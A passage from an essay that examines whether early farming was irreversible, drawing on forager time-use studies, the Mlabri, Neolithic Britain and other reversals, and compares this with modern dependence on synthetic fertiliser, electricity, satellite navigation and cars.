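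These figures are hard to reconcile with a 15-hour week, even for people who hardly ever buy or sell anything. But we can learn little from them about the change from foraging to farming, because only one of the eight societies, the Efe of central Africa, lived mainly by foraging. The Efe worked the second-shortest hours of any group in the study, including the industrialised countries. That fits Sahlins's argument, but one society is a very small sample.

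The two studies also differ on whether men or women worked longer hours with the change. Much of the Agta's farm work was for other people, so it resembles the commercial work that Bhui and colleagues studied. Yet commercial work was associated with longer hours for men in their data and for women among the Agta. One possible explanation is that most women in the eight societies already gardened, farmed or herded, and had lost their free time before they had anything to sell. The data cannot confirm this because they do not follow any society from foraging to farming.

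Hours don't fully measure how hard people work. Bhui and colleagues estimate that men who produce for their own use may spend more energy than men in commercial work, despite working shorter hours. Kaplan adds that researchers have to decide what counts as work. If lunch with a client is work, a long walk to keep up friendships in another camp may be work too.

The studies make it likely that many people who took up farming lost some free time, and that women often lost more. This agrees with Bowles's estimate that early cereals yielded less food per hour of work than wild foods. The loss was probably much smaller than the contrast between a forager's 15-hour week and a modern 40-hour week suggests.

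### Who could leave, refuse or feed themselves

People who work long hours may still be free, so autonomy has to be measured separately from working time. It is hard to define in general, but observers can check three parts of it: whether people can leave their group, refuse an order, and get food without anyone's permission.

Many mobile foragers do well on all three. Agta households often move between camps, and about half the adults in a camp are distantly related or unrelated to each other, so someone who quarrels with a neighbour can go and live elsewhere. Every !Kung adult could make the tools that people of their sex used, from wood, bone and fibre that anyone was free to take. The Yamana of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, exasperated the European farmers who hired them by working hard for a while and then resting for as long as they liked. They could hardly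 have done this if they had depended on those farmers for every meal.

But mobile foragers have obligations too. They may have no boss, but their neighbours can have a strong claim on what they produce. Aboriginal clans in Australia had their own territories, and during a drought they might have to look for food on land that belonged to others. The !Kung had to share food with the rest of their band. Such a duty can extend to crops. When the two Batek men planted rice, the rest of the group harvested it.

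Woodburn attributed this combination to how long people wait for the results of their work. In what he called immediate-return societies, people eat what they get within days. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* describes these societies as mobile and egalitarian, with no stores of food or accumulated wealth, and counts the Agta among them. In delayed-return societies, people put work into something that benefits them later, such as a boat, a fish trap, a store of dried food or a field.

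This difference helps to explain why farmers find it harder to leave than foragers do. Suppose a forager and a farmer each fall out with the most powerful man in their group. The forager can leave the next morning and lose, at most, a share of that day's meat. If the farmer leaves six months after sowing, the family loses six months of work and next year's food. The farmer may therefore put up with a lot of bullying before leaving is worthwhile. Whoever controls the land or the grain store can also punish disobedience without force, by refusing to let the family use it.

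Foraging does not guarantee autonomy. Some kinds of foraging involve delayed returns, as farming always does. The peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America lived on wild foods, above all salmon, which they stored in large amounts. They had nobles and commoners, and many of them kept slaves, most of whom they had captured in war. These slaves could not leave, refuse an order or freely get food.

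Farming by itself does not abolish equality either. Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, note that small-scale gardeners, like foragers, usually have less inequality of wealth and political power than societies with intensive agriculture. They define intensive agriculture as farming on permanent fields that people keep fertile with manure, compost or crop rotation, so that the land rarely lies fallow. A family that clears a new garden every few years has less to lose by moving than one that farms a field its grandparents improved.

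If this pattern also held in the past, the first people to plant crops gave up little of their autonomy. Their descendants lost it later, once they relied on particular fields and had less unclaimed land to move to. By then, most of them would have found it difficult to return to foraging, although some people did flee from states and live on wild food.

### Grain, taxes and rank

Archaeologists look for physical signs of inequality, such as differences in house size, because they cannot directly observe whether people were free to refuse orders. If a few houses in a village are far larger than the rest, some families were probably richer, although a large house may also have held a large family. Camps of mobile foragers leave few remains to measure. House size is also a poor guide to autonomy, because every family in a village could have lived in a hut of the same size and owed half its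 harvest to a lord in the nearest town.

The political scientist James Scott has argued that grain made this kind of taxation possible. The wheat in a field ripens at about the same time and must be harvested soon after, so a tax collector knows when to come. Grain is easy to measure and divide, and it keeps well enough to feed soldiers and officials for months. Farmers can leave many root crops in the ground and dig them up as needed, so a collector would have to find the crop, dig it up and carry away a heavy load that soon rots.

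On this account, a crop's danger to its growers depends on how easily others can take it, as well as on its yield. Rowthorn and Seabright's model rests on a similar idea, with raiders in place of tax collectors. The tax account would also help explain why people could farm for thousands of years before they had rulers, since a few rows of grain beside a mainly wild diet would hardly be worth the effort of taxing.

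The salmon-fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest had nobles and dependents without relying on grain. Like grain, salmon is harvested in a short season, and once dried it keeps for months and is easy to count. Rank may therefore depend on stored food in general, of which grain is the most widespread example. These peoples are a counterexample to the claim that rank requires grain, but not to Scott's narrower claim about states, because nobles who live in the same village as their dependents do not need the officials and records that a state uses to tax strangers.

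Showing that grain itself led to states is harder, because regions that grow grain differ from regions that grow roots in many other ways. Medupe and colleagues compared 1,188 societies in the *Ethnographic Atlas* and found that intensive agriculture was unlikely where rainfall was very high. In Africa it was also less common where tsetse flies, which spread disease to cattle, could thrive. Many root crops grow in these wet, disease-ridden places. If states were rare there, the cause could have been the crop, the shortage of draught animals or the difficulty of farming the same field every year. Denham and Donohue's finding that livestock best explains heavy dependence on farming in Africa and Eurasia raises the same problem. A convincing test has to compare societies that have similar land and animals but grow different crops.

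### Living foragers as a guide to the past

All the time-use studies, and most of the evidence on autonomy, come from people who lived thousands of years after farming began. Medupe and colleagues say there are no pure foragers today, and that those who keep part of the old way of life depend heavily on neighbours who do not forage. Even in the most closely studied Agta camps, foraging makes up an average of 67 per cent of outside work, according to *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*.

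Contact with farmers has both shortened and lengthened the time recent foragers need to feed themselves. Metal tools and cheap rice save them time, but settlers have taken land from many of them, cattle have grazed the plants they gather, and hunters with guns have killed their game. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so we cannot assume that foragers 12,000 years ago worked the 20 or 40 hours a week measured among recent ones.

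Researchers also disagree about how poor the foragers' land is. Sahlins thought farmers had driven foragers off the better land, so if even the remaining foragers had time to spare, earlier ones must have had more. But two teams found no difference in how much plant matter grows each year on foragers' and farmers' land. Medupe and colleagues think plant growth is a bad measure, because in a rainforest most of it is wood and leaves that people can't eat. Their own results suggest that many groups kept foraging or gardening where intensive agriculture was difficult, though such land may still be reasonably good for hunting.

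Which groups anthropologists studied may matter even more than the quality of the groups' land. Kelly (2013), in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, warns against treating foragers as a single type, whether as relics of the Stone Age or as the original affluent society. The !Kung, Hadza and Agta are well known partly because they were still foraging when anthropologists arrived. In south-eastern Australia, where fish were so plentiful that a few minutes' work could feed a whole group, settlers wiped out most of the foragers before anyone measured their working hours. Foragers could also settle, store food and acquire rank most easily along rich coasts and rivers. Evidence from living foragers could therefore make past foragers seem poorer and more equal than they were.

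## Societies that gave up farming

The most direct test of whether farming was irreversible is to look for people who gave it up. A convincing case needs evidence that a group relied on farming and that the same group, or its descendants, later lived without it, and very few cases have both.

### The Mlabri of Thailand

The Mlabri are a people of a few hundred who live in the mountain forests of northern Thailand and western Laos. Until recently they hunted, gathered and occasionally bartered with villagers. They built shelters of bamboo and banana leaves and moved on after a few days, when the leaves turned yellow. Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* that the Mlabri's ancestors were probably farmers, although some researchers took the Mlabri for the last remnant of an ancient forager culture.

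The researchers read a stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. All 58 Mlabri they tested had the same sequence, which nobody had found in any other human population. To estimate how few women could have founded such a group, they drew women at random from a population as varied as the Akha, a farming people in Thailand. When they drew two women, the DNA matched in 24 per cent of draws, but when they drew three, it matched in fewer than 1 per cent. The Mlabri therefore probably descend from no more than two or three unrelated women, and their Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, suggest at most six founding men. These founders lived roughly 500 to 800 years ago, although the margins of error are wide.

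A tiny group of founders could have been foragers already. But foragers such as the !Kung carry types of mitochondrial DNA that nearby farmers lack, whereas farming peoples near the Mlabri share the Mlabri type. The Mlabri language is closest to those of two farming peoples, the Khmu and the Tin. The Tin tell a story that several hundred years ago, villagers put two children on a raft and sent them down the river. The children escaped into the forest and became the Mlabri. The story fits the DNA well, but villagers could have made it up to explain their unusual neighbours.

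Waters (2005), in *Comment on “Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group”*, objected that no highlanders in Southeast Asia are purely farmers or purely foragers. Most do both, and the Mlabri may be at the foraging end of that range. They could have been skilled foragers who began to trade with settled villages about 600 years ago. Waters also pointed out that the farming peoples the study compared with the Mlabri lived hundreds of kilometres to the west and had no known contact with them. The study left out the peoples who did have contact with the Mlabri, such as the Khmu and the Tin.

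In *Authors' Reply*, Stoneking, Pakendorf and Oota (2005) said that the Mlabri did differ from their neighbours, since neither written records nor oral history describe them as growing crops. They also said that their data only suggested a return to foraging, and agreed that testing the neighbouring peoples would be useful.

Kutanan, Kampuansai and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand*, read complete mitochondrial genomes from 18 Mlabri and long stretches of the Y chromosome from ten. The results suggest that the group was founded within the past 1,000 years from one maternal and two paternal lines. The men's closest relatives were the Tin and the Khmu, although the maternal line was closer to other peoples of north-eastern Thailand. *Genetic evidence supports linguistic affinity of Mlabri* used DNA from across the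 genome and also favours farming ancestors, because the Mlabri do not branch off near the root of the Asian family tree, where a people descended from ancient foragers should.

The Mlabri therefore very likely descend from the same people as some of today's farmers. DNA can't show how much those ancestors farmed, so Waters's main point still holds. That point also makes a return to foraging easier to understand, because people who left a village where everyone foraged a little would have known much of what they needed. Oota and colleagues suggest that the founders may have been too few to farm. If so, they lost the means to farm and may not have preferred the forest.

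Researchers also disagree about whether the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, descend from farmers. According to Padilla-Iglesias and Derkx, they may descend from Guarani farmers who took refuge in the forest and forgot how to farm, as Ache mythology also implies. Alternatively, they may descend from foragers who adopted the Guarani language. The genetic evidence so far favours descent from farmers.

### Britain without cereals

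Britain may have undergone a much larger reversal. Cereals arrived there around 4000 BC, but Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argued that people largely stopped growing them around 3300 BC and lived mainly from their herds until crop farming surged around 1500 BC. People built Stonehenge during this period.

Stevens and Fuller used more than 700 radiocarbon dates, taken directly from the remains of crops and edible wild plants such as hazelnuts. Dating the grains themselves is important because they can slip down into older layers of soil. About 19 per cent of the dated crop remains had done so, most of them from 500 BC or later.

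Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, objected that this account did not fit Scotland and that the importance of crops probably varied from place to place. Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, replied that they had already made an exception for the Scottish islands, where people grew cereals until around 2850 BC. They rejected most of the evidence from the mainland because only four of Bishop's 13 sites there clearly had more than ten grains. They added that the number of dates from wild plants had fallen to 30 per cent of its earlier level, while the number from cereals had fallen to 13 per cent. A smaller population would explain why both fell, but not why cereals fell further.

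Bishop replied in *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains* that these numbers mostly reflect what archaeologists chose to date. Neolithic grains are often too small or too badly preserved to date, so excavators may date nutshell from the same site instead. Bishop pointed to large finds on the mainland, such as 3,546 grains at Lairg and 825 at Stoneyhill Farm. Bishop also complained that Stevens and Fuller had moved the collapse from 3350 BC to 2900 BC.

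Pottery gives another reason not to rely too heavily on burnt grain. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* reports traces of wheat in pots from Scottish crannogs, small artificial islands, that date from about 3600 to 3300 BC, in a region where charred wheat is almost unknown. People there apparently cooked wheat but left hardly any grains behind.

Bishop's evidence still shows a decline in cereals, but a later and patchier one. The directly dated grains from Stoneyhill Farm and the other mainland sites that Bishop lists are all from before about 2900 BC. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (Armit and Reich, 2021) reports little evidence of farming in Britain from 2900 to 2450 BC. The signs of reduced farming include fewer cavities in teeth, chemical signs that people ate more animal protein, regrowing woodland and few settlements. Two dates on barley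 from south-eastern Scotland are slight evidence that a few people kept farming. A gap of about 450 years in most of Britain is therefore much better supported than the 1,800 years that Stevens and Fuller first proposed.

People in Britain kept cattle and pigs, some of which they brought long distances to the great monuments, so they did not go back to living entirely on wild food. Stevens and Fuller estimate from the radiocarbon dates that the mainland population also fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. If that is roughly right, each remaining person had much more land for grazing and gathering. So Britain is not an example of a dense population giving up farming without losing many people.

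Stevens and Fuller blame a colder and wetter climate for the decline. The climate may have made cereals unreliable, but it did not determine how people responded. The Scottish islanders grew more barley, which tolerates cold better than wheat, while people further south moved around more and ate more wild food.

Crops returned to Britain as its population was changing. Migrants from continental Europe began to arrive by about 2450 BC, and within a few centuries they had replaced 93 per cent of the gene pool. Armit and Reich see no sign of large-scale violence and suggest that under-used land attracted the newcomers. Their explanation resembles the earlier example of two neighbouring valleys, in which a group that gives up farming loses its land to people who want to plough it. Disease may also have contributed to the replacement. The people who had given up cereals kept to their new way of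 life for centuries, but few of their descendants remained to continue it.

Forests that farmers had cleared could grow back. Stevens and Fuller cite a study of a lake in western Ireland where people left during a cool, wet period between 3360 and 3290 BC and woodland completely regrew. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* describes similar regrowth in northern France, southern Sweden and Denmark at various times between about 3100 and 2500 BC, and interprets it as a sign that people had abandoned fields and pastures. But regrowth shows only that people had stopped using the land for crops and animals, and many of them may have died or moved away.

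### Where crops failed or wild food returned

Polynesians who settled new islands usually took their crops with them. By about 1300, according to *Archaeological science meets Māori knowledge to model pre-Columbian sweet potato*, they had carried taro, yams and other plants across eastern Oceania. Oota and colleagues describe the settlers of the Chatham Islands and New Zealand's South Island as the best-known example of people who gave up farming. Their new homes were too cool to support the tropical crops, and the sea provided plenty of food.

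These settlers could keep fishing as their ancestors had. The ocean also protected the Moriori of the Chatham Islands from farmers who might have wanted their land, until Māori from New Zealand's North Island invaded in 1835, killing many Moriori and enslaving others.

In the lower Ica valley in Peru, farmers seem to have destroyed their own fields. EarthSky, a science news site, describes a University of Cambridge study of rubbish heaps from about 750 BC to AD 900. The earliest heaps contain snails, and sea urchins and mussels from the coast, an eight-hour journey away. People were growing maize, manioc and pumpkins by the first century BC, and farmed intensively a few hundred years later. About 500 years after that, the heaps again contain snails, shellfish and wild plants, but no crops.

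The researchers think that farmers had cleared too much of the huarango woodland, whose roots held the floodplain's soil together. Floods then cut into the bare ground and left the irrigation canals too high to receive water. David Beresford-Jones, one of the researchers, says that these changes "became irreversible". People in this valley therefore could not return to farming. They eventually abandoned much of the area, so the later rubbish heaps show how some of those who remained lived, but don't show that wild food could support everyone.

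The early maize growers of the American Southwest may have come closer to choosing freely whether to farm. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Agriculture Didn’t Plow Under the Hunters*, an archaeologist notes that maize arrived there about 3,800 years ago, but lasting communities based on it appeared only about 1,500 years ago. In between, people planted when drought made wild seeds scarce and stopped when the rain returned. Eventually the region became so crowded that they had nowhere left to forage and had to keep farming even in wet years.

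This account closely matches Lenton and Scheffer's model, in which people can stop farming until their numbers exceed what wild food can support. But it comes from a short opinion piece that does not give the underlying data. Another of the piece's examples, that the Hidatsa of the northern Plains gave up farming to hunt bison when horses arrived, is doubtful because Hidatsa villages were still growing maize in the nineteenth century. The Crow, who had split off from the Hidatsa, did give up farming for the hunt.

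### Farming a little for thousands of years

The maize growers look unusual partly because archaeologists sort societies into foragers and farmers. Smith calls the economies in between "low-level food production" and argues that scholars often classify them as one or the other. For example, scholars often call the Jomon of Japan and the Hopewell societies of eastern North America "complex" foragers, but the Jomon grew some domesticated crops, and the Hopewell grew maize and at least seven native seed plants about 2,000 years ago.

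A society that gets only a tenth of its food from crops can stop planting without much trouble. Archaeologists who class such a society as "farming" see its return to wild food as a dramatic escape from farming, while those who class it as "foraging" may not notice a reversal at all.

*Parallel worlds and mixed economies* (Oras, Tõrv and colleagues, 2023) examines bones and pottery from Estonia and Latvia, where migrants of the Corded Ware culture introduced livestock between about 2700 and 2500 BC. The foragers who already lived there went on hunting and fishing beside them for nearly a thousand years, with no sign that they took up farming.

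The migrants themselves got only part of their food from farming. About a tenth of their pots contained traces of dairy products, but a third had held fish or other aquatic food, and archaeologists have not securely linked any cereal grains to them. One man ate mainly food from the land as a child but more aquatic food as an adult. Domestic animals came to dominate the region's animal bones only around 1000 BC, some 1,500 years after their arrival. A mixed economy could therefore last for about 60 generations.

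### Whether people chose to leave

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that people moved in and out of farming for thousands of years, often deliberately. They reject the idea that planting crops committed a society to villages, kings and taxes. Drawing on Stevens and Fuller, they say that the builders of Stonehenge, for example, turned away from cereals but kept their animals.

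Critics of the book, such as the historian Walter Scheidel, object that it gives too much weight to ideas and free choice and too little to material conditions. Early Britain illustrates how hard it is to separate the two. Bishop disputes how far cereals declined, and Stevens and Fuller, who think the decline was real, attribute it largely to bad weather. Nobody can tell from seeds whether people disliked farming, had ritual reasons to avoid it or were tired of failed harvests.

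Graeber and Wengrow are right that early farmers could often give up farming. The northeast Baltic and the long gap between the first crops and heavy reliance on them support this. But a crowded farming society could not necessarily stop just because people planting small gardens could. Their argument is strong against the idea that the first sowing was a point of no return, but much weaker against the idea that farming became irreversible later.

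### Conditions for a return

The known cases differ in many ways, but they have several conditions in common.

| Case | Population | Wild food | Foraging skills | Neighbours | Who gave up farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mlabri | A handful of founders | Mountain forest | Probably familiar from village life | Farmers, who traded with them | A very small group |
| Britain | Fell, perhaps to a quarter | Hazelnuts, in addition to herds | Farmers already gathered wild plants | Overseas, until migrants arrived | Most of the region, but only cereals |
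| Chatham Islands and southern New Zealand | Small groups of settlers | Rich fishing and shellfish | Settlers already fished | None on the Chathams until 1835 | Whole communities |
| Lower Ica valley | People left much of the area | Snails, shellfish and wild plants | Unknown | Unknown | Those who remained |
| American Southwest, until about 1,500 years ago | Low | Wild seeds in wet years | In regular use | Not yet crowded | Probably whole communities, repeatedly |

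A small population is the most consistent of these conditions. In every case, the people who gave up farming were few to begin with or had become few, so none of the cases counts against the population ratchet.

The role of lost skills is harder to judge. Where there is evidence, the people who gave up farming had probably never stopped gathering, hunting or fishing. This is consistent with the idea that lost skills kept other farmers from leaving, but doesn't prove it, because the people who left were also helped by their small numbers.

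Hostile neighbours did not prevent every society from giving up farming. The Mlabri lived among farmers, but in high forests that few farmers would have wanted to plough, and they had useful things to trade. The Moriori and the people of Neolithic Britain were surrounded by sea. Both eventually lost most of their land to newcomers, so a society may be able to live without farming for a long time and still be vulnerable to people who farm.

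Most of these people probably had little choice. Crops would not grow on the Chathams, erosion ruined the fields at Ica, and the Mlabri founders may have been outcasts. Britain is a mixed case, since bad weather made cereals risky but people could have responded as the Scottish islanders did. Only the Southwestern maize growers seem to have stopped because wild food had become more attractive, and the evidence for them is thin. The cases show that people could live without farming when they had to, but they are much weaker evidence of whether ordinary farmers who disliked their lives could have stopped farming.

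### The reversals nobody can see

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how often people gave up farming. A family that left its village to live in the forest, then died there or returned after a couple of years, would leave almost nothing for archaeologists to find. Even a group that succeeded could later have taken up farming again or married into a farming population, and its descendants would now look like people whose ancestors had never stopped farming.

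Genetic methods also miss some kinds of reversal. Researchers noticed the Mlabri partly because so few people founded the group. If 5,000 villagers had taken up foraging together, their DNA would have stayed varied, and geneticists might have seen nothing unusual. If the villagers had then married local foragers, their descendants might look like a long-established forager people. This may be why the origins of the Punan of Borneo and the Sirionó of Bolivia, which Oota and colleagues list as disputed, are hard to settle.

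Other errors make reversals look more common than they were. Rowley-Conwy, Gron and colleagues (2020), in *The Earliest Farming in Britain*, point out that a fire can char 1,000 seeds in a few moments, so a sample may come from a single accident and be poor evidence of what people usually ate. A crop may be missing only because nobody burnt it. Bishop adds that later ploughing may have destroyed many of the fields and houses that would have shown that people were still farming.

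These errors affect some reversals more than others. Small groups could have given up farming without leaving a trace, so there were probably many more such cases than anyone knows about. A dense farming society that turned to wild food would have left empty villages, overgrown fields and a sudden change in its rubbish, as at Ica. Archaeologists could still mistake such a change for a collapse or a migration, but they would be much less likely to miss it altogether.

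## Modern technologies that were kept, and some that were given up

Few people are known to have given up farming, and those who did had other food to live on. Farming could be a special case, because for thousands of years it increased the number of people who depended on it. More recent technologies can be compared with it, and there are better records of what people lost when they went without them.

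### Synthetic fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, but in a form plants can't use. Farmers used to get it from manure, from legumes such as beans, whose roots house bacteria that capture nitrogen, and from limited deposits of guano and Chilean saltpetre. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated an artificial method, and Carl Bosch had it working on an industrial scale by 1913. The Haber–Bosch process passes nitrogen from the air and hydrogen, which now comes mostly from natural gas, over an iron catalyst at high temperature and at least 100 times atmospheric pressure:

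N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The product is ammonia, and about four-fifths of it goes into fertilisers such as urea.

Smil (1999) estimated that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be alive without ammonia synthesis. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, put the share at 44 per cent in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008.

These estimates depend on how much harvests would have grown without synthetic nitrogen. A hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Erisman assumes that other improvements alone would have raised productivity by 20 per cent. A hectare would then support about 2.3 people, 53 per cent of the actual number, so the other 47 per cent depend on synthetic nitrogen. If other improvements had raised productivity by 50 per cent instead, the share dependent on synthetic nitrogen would be about a third, which is still more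 than two billion people.

The estimates also assume present diets and levels of waste. In 2005 farms used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy products and meat. Smil thought rich countries could use much less fertiliser by eating less meat and producing less surplus food. In poor, crowded countries, however, even the most careful recycling of waste and the widest planting of legumes could not supply enough nitrogen. The world could therefore cut its use of synthetic fertiliser considerably, but could not give it up without a famine or a much smaller population. Population growth, which had already made farming hard to leave, has made synthetic fertiliser hard to leave too.

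### Sri Lanka's ban

In spring 2021, Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, banned imports of chemical fertilisers and pesticides to make the country's farming organic. The official reason was public health, but Sri Lanka was also running out of foreign currency and spending about $400 million a year on imported fertiliser. The government lifted the last of the ban that November.

Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, found that Sri Lanka's fertiliser imports fell by 99 per cent within four months. Using satellite images, they estimated that rice yields in the next main growing season fell by 32 per cent, although farmers planted as much land as before. Official statistics show a fall of 34 per cent, according to the Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season*. The two figures are not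 independent, because the researchers calibrated the satellite method with official yields. A survey of farmers found a fall of more than 50 per cent, according to the Daily Mirror's *Gota's shift to organic farming led to 50% drop in rice yield*. Sri Lanka normally grows almost all its own rice, but its rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 tonnes in 2021, according to Global Press Journal.

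The lack of fertiliser was probably not the only cause. Farmers had also lost their pesticides. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of farmers reported more pests, weeds and crop disease. Fertiliser also remained scarce after the ban ended, because world prices were high and the country could not pay.

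Ghose and colleagues estimate that the average loss was equivalent to only 1.5 per cent of income, and that farmers lost the equivalent of 4 to 8 per cent. These estimates are probably too low, because they come from a model in which farmers still use half as much fertiliser as before and no crop's yield falls by more than about 14 per cent. Ghose and colleagues observed rice yields fall by more than twice that much.

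Supporters of organic farming blamed the speed of the change, since soil takes several seasons to adjust. Drechsel and colleagues tested whether a slower transition could have worked. They assumed that over four years Sri Lanka came to compost 80 to 90 per cent of its biodegradable waste and 95 per cent of the sludge from its septic tanks, and collected far more manure. Rice alone would still have lacked about 32,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, between a third and a half of what it needs. Filling the gap with imported seaweed fertiliser would have cost about $159 million a year, more than the $114 million Sri Lanka had been paying for all the urea its rice needed.

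Sri Lanka did depend on synthetic fertiliser, and bad planning only worsened the consequences of giving it up. But the country could reverse its decision within a year and buy rice abroad in the meantime. If the whole world gave up synthetic fertiliser, no country would have spare rice to sell.

### Electricity

Electricity created dependence without first causing population growth. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, asked households and businesses in and around Chicago what they would do in a long power cut, and used the answers in a model of the regional economy. They estimated that outages of one, three and 14 days would cost $1.8 billion, $3.7 billion and $15.2 billion.

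Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues, in *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, express these losses as 1.3, 2.6 and 10.4 per cent of three months' output. One day is about 1.1 per cent of three months, so a one-day outage costs slightly more than the area produces in a day. A two-week outage costs about two-thirds of what the area produces in two weeks, perhaps because people have time to move work elsewhere or rent generators. Doubling the amount of backup power would reduce the losses by only 11 to 14 per cent, and least in the longest outage.

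These figures cover one region, with help available from outside. A national failure would be worse, because other networks need electricity too. Professional Security quotes the British government's 2023 risk register, which warns that losing the whole grid would disrupt telecommunications, water, sewage, fuel and gas, and would cost lives. Restoring power could take up to seven days. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, some areas were without it for up to 19 hours, according to *Energy Explained* (2025) from NESO, which operates Britain's grid. From 31 December 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days, under a standard described in its *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2025).

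Plans for a grid failure are mostly plans to restart the grid. Hospitals and some businesses have generators, but no country maintains another way to run its cities if electricity is lost permanently.

### Satellite navigation and timing

People use navigation satellites to find their location and to get the time to within a tiny fraction of a second. According to the UK Government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023), the satellites bring the country benefits of £13.6 billion a year, but losing them for seven days would cost £7.6 billion. That is almost 30 times the benefits they bring in a normal week, which are worth about £260 million.

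Part of this gap arises because the estimate includes £1.3 billion in losses at ports, for example, but leaves out what ports gain in normal times. Most of it, though, probably reflects how people have adapted, which can make losing a technology cost much more than having it was ever worth. The benefits are measured against a Britain that had never relied on satellites, where ports would have other equipment and ambulance crews would know how to find an address without them. The losses are measured against today's Britain, where automatic cranes would stop and many people no longer have the maps, instruments or skills they once used.

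The losses also vary greatly between industries. Stock exchanges and high-frequency traders would lose nothing in a seven-day outage, because their own clocks stay accurate long after the signal disappears. Aviation would lose only about £4 million, since crewed aircraft have other ways to navigate. Both industries use satellites heavily, but they kept or bought alternatives. The UK Government estimates that suitable backups could reduce the total loss by almost half.

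Britain has begun to build some ground-based systems. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) describes a network of radio transmitters that would start work in 2028 and be complete by 2030, although the dates are not a firm commitment. The department's *National Timing Centre (NTC) Delivery Programme 2* (2026), published in July, is a contract award notice for a time signal.

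American estimates are lower relative to the size of the economy, at about $1 billion a day. The Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS* puts the loss at up to $45 billion if a 30-day outage came during planting season. Nobody has been able to check such estimates against a real month-long outage. A sudden failure of satellites or an AI service also shows only the cost of losing a technology before anyone has had time to adjust, and giving it up over 20 years could cost far less.

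### The car and radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the Austrian social critic Ivan Illich described how a technology can remove its alternatives. He used the term "radical monopoly" for when one type of product, rather than one company, takes over a need that people used to meet in other ways. His main example was the car. Once most people drive, shops and workplaces move further apart and fast roads cut across the old footpaths, so walking no longer gets people where they need to go.

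Suppose a village shop needs 60 of the village's 100 households as customers. If 45 households buy cars and drive to a supermarket instead, the shop closes, and the other 55 have to travel too. Some of them buy a car only because the shop has gone, so an observer who counted cars would mistake their purchases for a liking for driving. Unlike in ordinary path dependence, these households switch because the alternative has become worse, much as foraging did when clearing forest for fields destroyed wild food.

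Illich argued in *Energy and Equity* (1974) that the car did not save time. He estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving, parking and earning the money to pay for his car, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The calculation usefully includes time spent on the car beyond driving it, but it leaves out what drivers gain from being able to reach more jobs, friends and hospitals.

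The history of the car also shows that a radical monopoly can weaken. Dutch cities were filling up with traffic until the 1970s, when they began to build cycle paths and restrict cars. People in the Netherlands now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Rebuilding the streets took decades and gave people a choice about many journeys, but most Dutch households still own a car.

### Giving up a means but keeping its function

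People can depend on a function, such as keeping food cold, without depending on any particular way of providing it. When societies have deliberately abandoned a technology, it was usually just one way of providing such a function.

| Technology | Function | Main replacements | Where it lasted longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying refrigerants | Cooling | Other gases | Related uses, such as asthma inhalers |
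| Leaded petrol | Preventing engine knock | Better refining, other additives | Small piston-engined aircraft |
| German nuclear power | Generating electricity | Renewables, coal and imports | Three reactors, which closed in April 2023 |

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard refrigerants for much of the twentieth century. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Families kept their refrigerators, and most never noticed which gas was inside. CFCs stayed in use longer where replacements took longer to develop. For example, governments let manufacturers keep using them in asthma inhalers until they had safe alternatives. Some of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries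 agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop fuel from igniting too early in the engine. Engineers already knew that ethanol would work too, but lead was cheap and profitable. Rich countries started to remove lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021, so the worldwide phase-out took about half a century even though substitutes were available.

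Germany's exit from nuclear power, which meant replacing one source of electricity with others, was more expensive. Reactors supplied about 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2010, and the government closed several of them after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Renewables grew quickly, but without the closures they might have replaced coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output in the early years, and that most of the cost to society came from deaths caused by air pollution.

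Defining a technology's function vaguely enough would make this pattern true by definition, because a substitute could always be found. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003. Ordinary aircraft replaced it as a way to cross the Atlantic, but not as a way to cross in three and a half hours. Few people depended on that speed, so airlines could drop it without a replacement. The pattern should therefore be judged by whether the people who rely on a technology can still get what they would suffer from losing, in sufficient quantity and at a price they can pay.

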